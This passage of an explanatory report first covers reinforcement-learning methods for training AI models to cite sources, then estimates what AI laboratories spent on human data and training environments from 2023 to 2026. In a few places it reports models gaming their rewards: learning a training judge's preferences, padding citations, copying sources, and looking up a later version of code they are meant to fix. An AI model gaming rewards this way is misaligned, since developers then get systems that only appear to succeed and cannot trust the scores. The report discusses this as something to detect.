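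In the main run, however, citations later got worse, and the researchers switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to the end at step 4,000. The shorter test had ended too early to show the decline. A model apparently keeps citing well for a while without the reward, but not indefinitely.

Automatic rewards can move the expense from annotators to computing. DR Tulu's final run took about 27,000 GPU-hours over 70 days, which would cost about $81,000 at $3 an hour for an H100, before any fees for searches and judging. The company in the earlier example had budgeted $100,000 for one round of human labels. However, DR Tulu's run taught the model much more than citing, and a company could train for less time.

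### The people still involved

None of the three methods needs people to compare cited answers. They still depend on other human work, or on models already trained with human labels.

| | SelfCite | Aalto's quoting method | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a citation | Not rewarded separately | Needed to earn any reward | Rewarded directly |
| Support | Judged by the text's effect on the model | Judged by relevance and coverage | Judged claim by claim |
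| Usefulness to readers | Not considered | Not considered | Only for missing citations |
| Material for training | Citations made with proprietary models, in the main version | Correct answers and labels for evidence pages | Users' questions, GPT-5's examples and some ready-made rubrics |
| Scoring of the final test | GPT-4o | Marked regions and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Models, using rubrics that people wrote or checked |

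The page labels in the Aalto data didn't affect the reward. The researchers used them to select up to 30 pages around the evidence, because the full documents were too long for training. A developer with only questions and answers would need another way to choose the pages. Some of DR Tulu's ready-made rubrics came from *Rubrics as Rewards*, where a model wrote them from reference answers.

The evidence is weakest on whether the judges' scores are reliable. GPT-4o supplied SelfCite's citation scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied those in the DR Tulu table. The papers' main results don't include a test of how often people would agree with those scores. Only the Aalto results include a measure that needs no judge, the overlap with marked regions, and precision fell on that measure.

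A judge's instructions can also be lenient. When only a source's title is available, one prompt in the DR Tulu paper tells the judge to count the source as supporting a claim if the title suggests the paper is likely to be relevant, though a person checking a medical report would want to see more than the title.

Shao and colleagues also found that the versions with the highest training rewards didn't always do best on outside tests. They suggest a model can learn the preferences of its training judge, the problem Mahmoud and colleagues measured with rubrics.

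A developer could test a judge on several hundred passages that people have labeled by whether each supports the claim that cites it, and could reuse the set for each new judge. The set would need new examples when a model found a new way to earn the reward, such as padding its citations or copying its sources, and someone would have to read the model's answers to notice the change.

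## What AI laboratories spent on human data, 2023 to 2026

The available figures suggest that AI developers are spending far more on human data (labels, written answers and other training material made by people) than they did in 2023, even though labels from models now cost a few cents or less and could in principle let them spend much less. AI laboratories rarely publish what they pay for human data, so most estimates start from the revenue of the companies that sell it.

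### An estimate for 2024

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They added up revenue estimates for major vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox to get the labelling cost, and public figures for models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 to get the computing cost.

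The computing figure, as stated, covers only each model's final training run and leaves out data centre construction and earlier research. This makes the comparison with vendor revenue uneven, because that revenue includes labels for experiments, abandoned models and models missing from the list, while the computing figure excludes the computing used for all of these.

Vendor revenue also covers much more than preference labels, including written answers, test questions and, at Mercor, fees for recruiting ordinary staff, but it excludes what laboratories pay annotators they employ directly.

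Even the revenue of the largest vendor, Scale AI, is uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for 2024. Kourabi and Patel (2026) put it above $1.4 billion in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. This difference of more than $500 million could change the ratio considerably.

Company-wide budgets show much more spending on computing than on human data. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025 went to computing and infrastructure. The other $5.32 billion covered everything else, including salaries and human data, so human data must have cost less than computing. The computing bill was about three times that of 2024, which implies roughly $2.4 billion in 2024. That is well above either estimate of Scale's revenue from all its customers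 that year, though the computing bill presumably includes the cost of running Claude for users.

OpenAI's forecasts support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* says the company expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on training data in one year and expected that amount to fall. The two forecasts may cover different years, and it is unclear whether the data figure covers human labels, licensed text or both. Human data may have cost more than the final training runs in 2024, but these budgets make it very unlikely that it cost more than all computing.

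Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't describe the whole market. If vendors earned $2 billion in 2024, it would mean they earned only $23 million in 2023, yet Lambert estimates that Meta spent $8 million on labels for Llama 2 alone.

Zhu and Kang say the result was largely due to Mercor, whose annualized revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. A company of that size couldn't have multiplied the market total by 88, so the 88 may be an average of the vendors' separate growth rates. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by a private-company research firm, also puts Mercor's annualized revenue at only $34.6 million at the end of 2024.

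### An assumed price of $100 per example

Zhu and Kang add two case studies with much higher ratios: MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, and SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. Both have published training costs and data amounts but no published labelling costs, so Zhu and Kang assumed $100 per example.

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 140,000 | 600 |
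| Computing cost | $500,000 | $360 |
| Data cost at $100 per example | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Data cost divided by computing cost | 28 | 167 |
| The same ratio at $10 per example | 2.8 | 17 |
| Price at which data and computing cost the same | $3.57 | $0.60 |

If a person wrote or checked each example, data probably did cost more than computing. If a model supplied the labels at one cent each, MiniMax's labels would have cost $1,400, or 0.3 percent of the cost of computing (last row). Zhu and Kang acknowledge that their MiniMax figure is what the data would cost if people had labelled it. The ratios therefore estimate the cost of doing the work by hand, not what the developers spent.

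### Mercor's revenue in 2026

Mercor recruits experts, such as doctors and lawyers, to produce training data. The Information, a technology news site that saw Mercor's financial documents, reported that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. This was 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million. About 91 percent of the half-year revenue, or $559 million, came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its largest customers.

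*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account, gives more details from the documents but mistakenly describes the 70 percent as growth over the same period a year earlier. That would put revenue for the first half of 2025 at $361 million, which is hard to believe for a company with annualized revenue of $34.6 million at the start of that year.

Mercor's gross revenue is the right figure for what laboratories spend, because it is the full amount they pay before Mercor pays its contractors. According to 茄子, contractors receive about two-thirds of gross revenue. On $614 million, that leaves Mercor roughly $205 million for its other costs and any profit.

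The other $410 million or so is a better measure of the human work. Sacra puts average pay above $85 an hour, so the money would buy at most 4.8 million hours. That maximum is more than 900 times the hours contractors spent on demonstrations and comparisons for WebGPT.

Some of the larger numbers attached to Mercor are run rates, which multiply one month's revenue by 12.

| Measure of gross revenue | Amount |
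|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025, implied by The Information's report | about $361 million |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $760 million |
| First half of 2026 | $614 million |
| Run rate, June 2026 | $2 billion |
| Run rate, end of October 2026, estimated by Sacra | $3 billion |

A $2 billion run rate means Mercor took in about $167 million in June. The other five months of the half-year must have averaged about $89 million, so June was an unusually strong month. Sacra's October figure, an outside estimate, is already above the $2.8 billion Mercor had told investors to expect by the end of the year.

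In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026). The round included a tender for employees, so some of the money went to staff selling their shares. The valuation reflects what investors expect Mercor to earn in future and is weak evidence of what laboratories spend now.

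### Surge AI, Scale AI and the rest of the market

The revenue of Surge AI, which supplied most of WebGPT's contractors, is harder to measure. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that the company's run rate was close to $1 billion.

Scale AI has lost much of its business with other laboratories since its 2025 deal with Meta. Kourabi and Patel report that several of them mostly stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to learn which data they needed most. Bloomberg had reported that Scale expected $2 billion in revenue for 2025, but that forecast is not a reliable estimate of its actual revenue.

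In July 2026, Scale AI appointed a new chief executive in a move towards selling AI to businesses (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). In December it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI laboratories (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Scale says it is still investing in that work.

Some of Mercor's growth therefore probably came from customers who had left Scale, but other vendors were growing too. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that micro1 increased its gross run rate from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, and that Handshake passed $1 billion earlier in 2026. Innodata, a smaller, publicly traded vendor, had revenue of $90.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 54 percent from a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *Innodata (INOD) Stock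 Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins*.

The run rates for Mercor in June, Handshake, micro1 and Surge add up to about $4.5 billion. This sum is too rough to use as a market estimate because it combines different months and includes customers that don't develop foundation models. It is still about three times the higher 2024 estimate for Scale, the largest vendor that year. Cheaper methods may have slowed the growth in spending, but they don't seem to have reduced the total.

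### From rating answers to building tasks

Contractors' work has changed. When Mercor's run rate was $100 million, Palazzolo's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* described its contractors as rating a model's answers or teaching it a better approach. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel were describing contractors who design tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score a model's attempts, often by writing a rubric. Some still grade answers.

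Many of these tasks take place in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at laboratories and environment companies. One of their examples is a copy of Airbnb's website with realistic listings, where a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom in a city for certain dates. The model clicks through the site, and a program or another model grades the result.

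Prices vary widely.

| Product | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task, including a way to grade it | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with an environment company | often six or seven figures a quarter |

A task at the bottom of that range costs as much as 33 to 100 generalist preference judgments, at the $2 to $6 each estimated earlier. Exclusive rights to a product cost about four or five times as much as buying it on a shared basis with other laboratories. Some vendors now sell ready-made datasets to several customers, and Inc. Russia reports gross margins of 80 to 90 percent on the ones micro1 sells. A laboratory can save money by buying a shared dataset, but its competitors may be training on the same data.

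Vendors that started by selling labels have begun selling environments to meet demand. Barber and Denain list Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing among the sellers. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating business applications for AI agents to practise on.

### Environments last longer than their tasks

Developers can reuse an environment to train new models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies as one-time purchases, at about $20,000 each, and reuses them for later models. But the tasks become less useful over time, so reusing environments may not avoid the kind of recurring cost that preference labels have.

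Reinforcement learning compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time at the start. One suggested that a developer might replace a task with harder ones once the success rate reached about 70 percent.

Suppose a developer buys one website copy for $20,000 and 200 tasks for it. At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks cost $40,000 to $400,000. If the next model can solve most of them, the developer keeps the website but has to pay to replace the tasks, which were the larger expense. Tasks, like preference labels, become less useful with each new model, in their case because they become too easy.

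People also have to check tasks repeatedly for reward hacking, such as a model looking up a later version of the code it is supposed to repair. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as a leading concern, and one said preventing it took many rounds of revision. Interviewees also had trouble finding people to manage the experts and making sure contractors weren't using language models to do the job.

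### Why laboratories pay more for a task

Computing gives developers a reason to buy expensive tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that the two are complements, meaning that spending more on one makes the other more valuable. They assume that a model will soon write about 500,000 tokens in each attempt and make 64 attempts at a task. At $15 per million tokens, the cost per training run is

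500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400, so a developer who saves a few hundred dollars by buying a badly designed task may waste much more on computing. One prediction was that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it benefits if customers accept this argument. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, probably more than xAI spent on the computing. Barber and Denain's later price range of $200 to $2,000 is mostly below the prediction but well above $100.

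These figures reverse the ratios for MiniMax-M1 and SkyRL-SQL. If a task costs $200 to $2,000 and the computing costs $2,400, computing costs 1.2 to 12 times as much as the task. The difference comes mainly from how much computing a developer uses per example, which was 60 cents' worth for SkyRL-SQL.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would be about a seventh of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025. The actual amount may have been quite different.

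### Two explanations for the growth

One explanation is that the recurring cost has shifted to experts who write tasks, solutions and rubrics. Models and programs now make many of the judgments that people used to make, and laboratories spend more than the resulting savings on these experts. The change in what vendors sell supports this explanation, as does the fact that tasks become less useful over time.

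The other explanation is that cheaper supervision has led developers to train more skills. If teaching a skill costs half as much, a laboratory may decide to teach three times as many and spend more overall. Training has certainly become broader. Barber and Denain's interviewees saw rapid growth in office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and Kourabi and Patel report rising spending on photography, music and design. Foody points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model, though he has a commercial interest in selling those evaluations.

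Both things are probably happening. The evidence for the move to other expert work is stronger, because vendors and buyers describe it directly. Whether lower costs caused the wider training is much less clear, because laboratories also had far more money and computing power in 2026 than in 2023 and might have added these skills even if labels had stayed expensive.

Vendor revenue can't settle the question, as an invented laboratory shows.

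| | 2024 | 2026, if the cost moved | 2026, if training spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills trained | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Preference labels per skill | $8 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Other expert work per skill | $2 million | $19 million | $4 million |
| Total | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Vendors' revenue can double because each skill costs twice as much to train, or because each skill costs half as much and the laboratory chooses to train more of them.

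To tell these apart, researchers would need a laboratory's spending on each skill over several years, divided into labels, tasks, rubrics and environments. They would also need first purchases recorded separately from repeat purchases, since only the repeats measure a recurring cost. Records of hours worked would help too, because a laboratory that replaces generalists with doctors may spend more even if it buys fewer hours. Researchers would also have to account for quality, because a laboratory may spend more on an old skill simply to make the model better at it.

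Vendor revenue may become an even poorer substitute for such records. OpenAI is building its own human data team, according to Kourabi and Patel, so its payments to vendors could fall while its spending on people rises. Mercor expects to earn more from AI startups and large companies in other industries than from foundation-model developers by 2028, according to 茄子. Its revenue could then keep growing even if the laboratories spent less.
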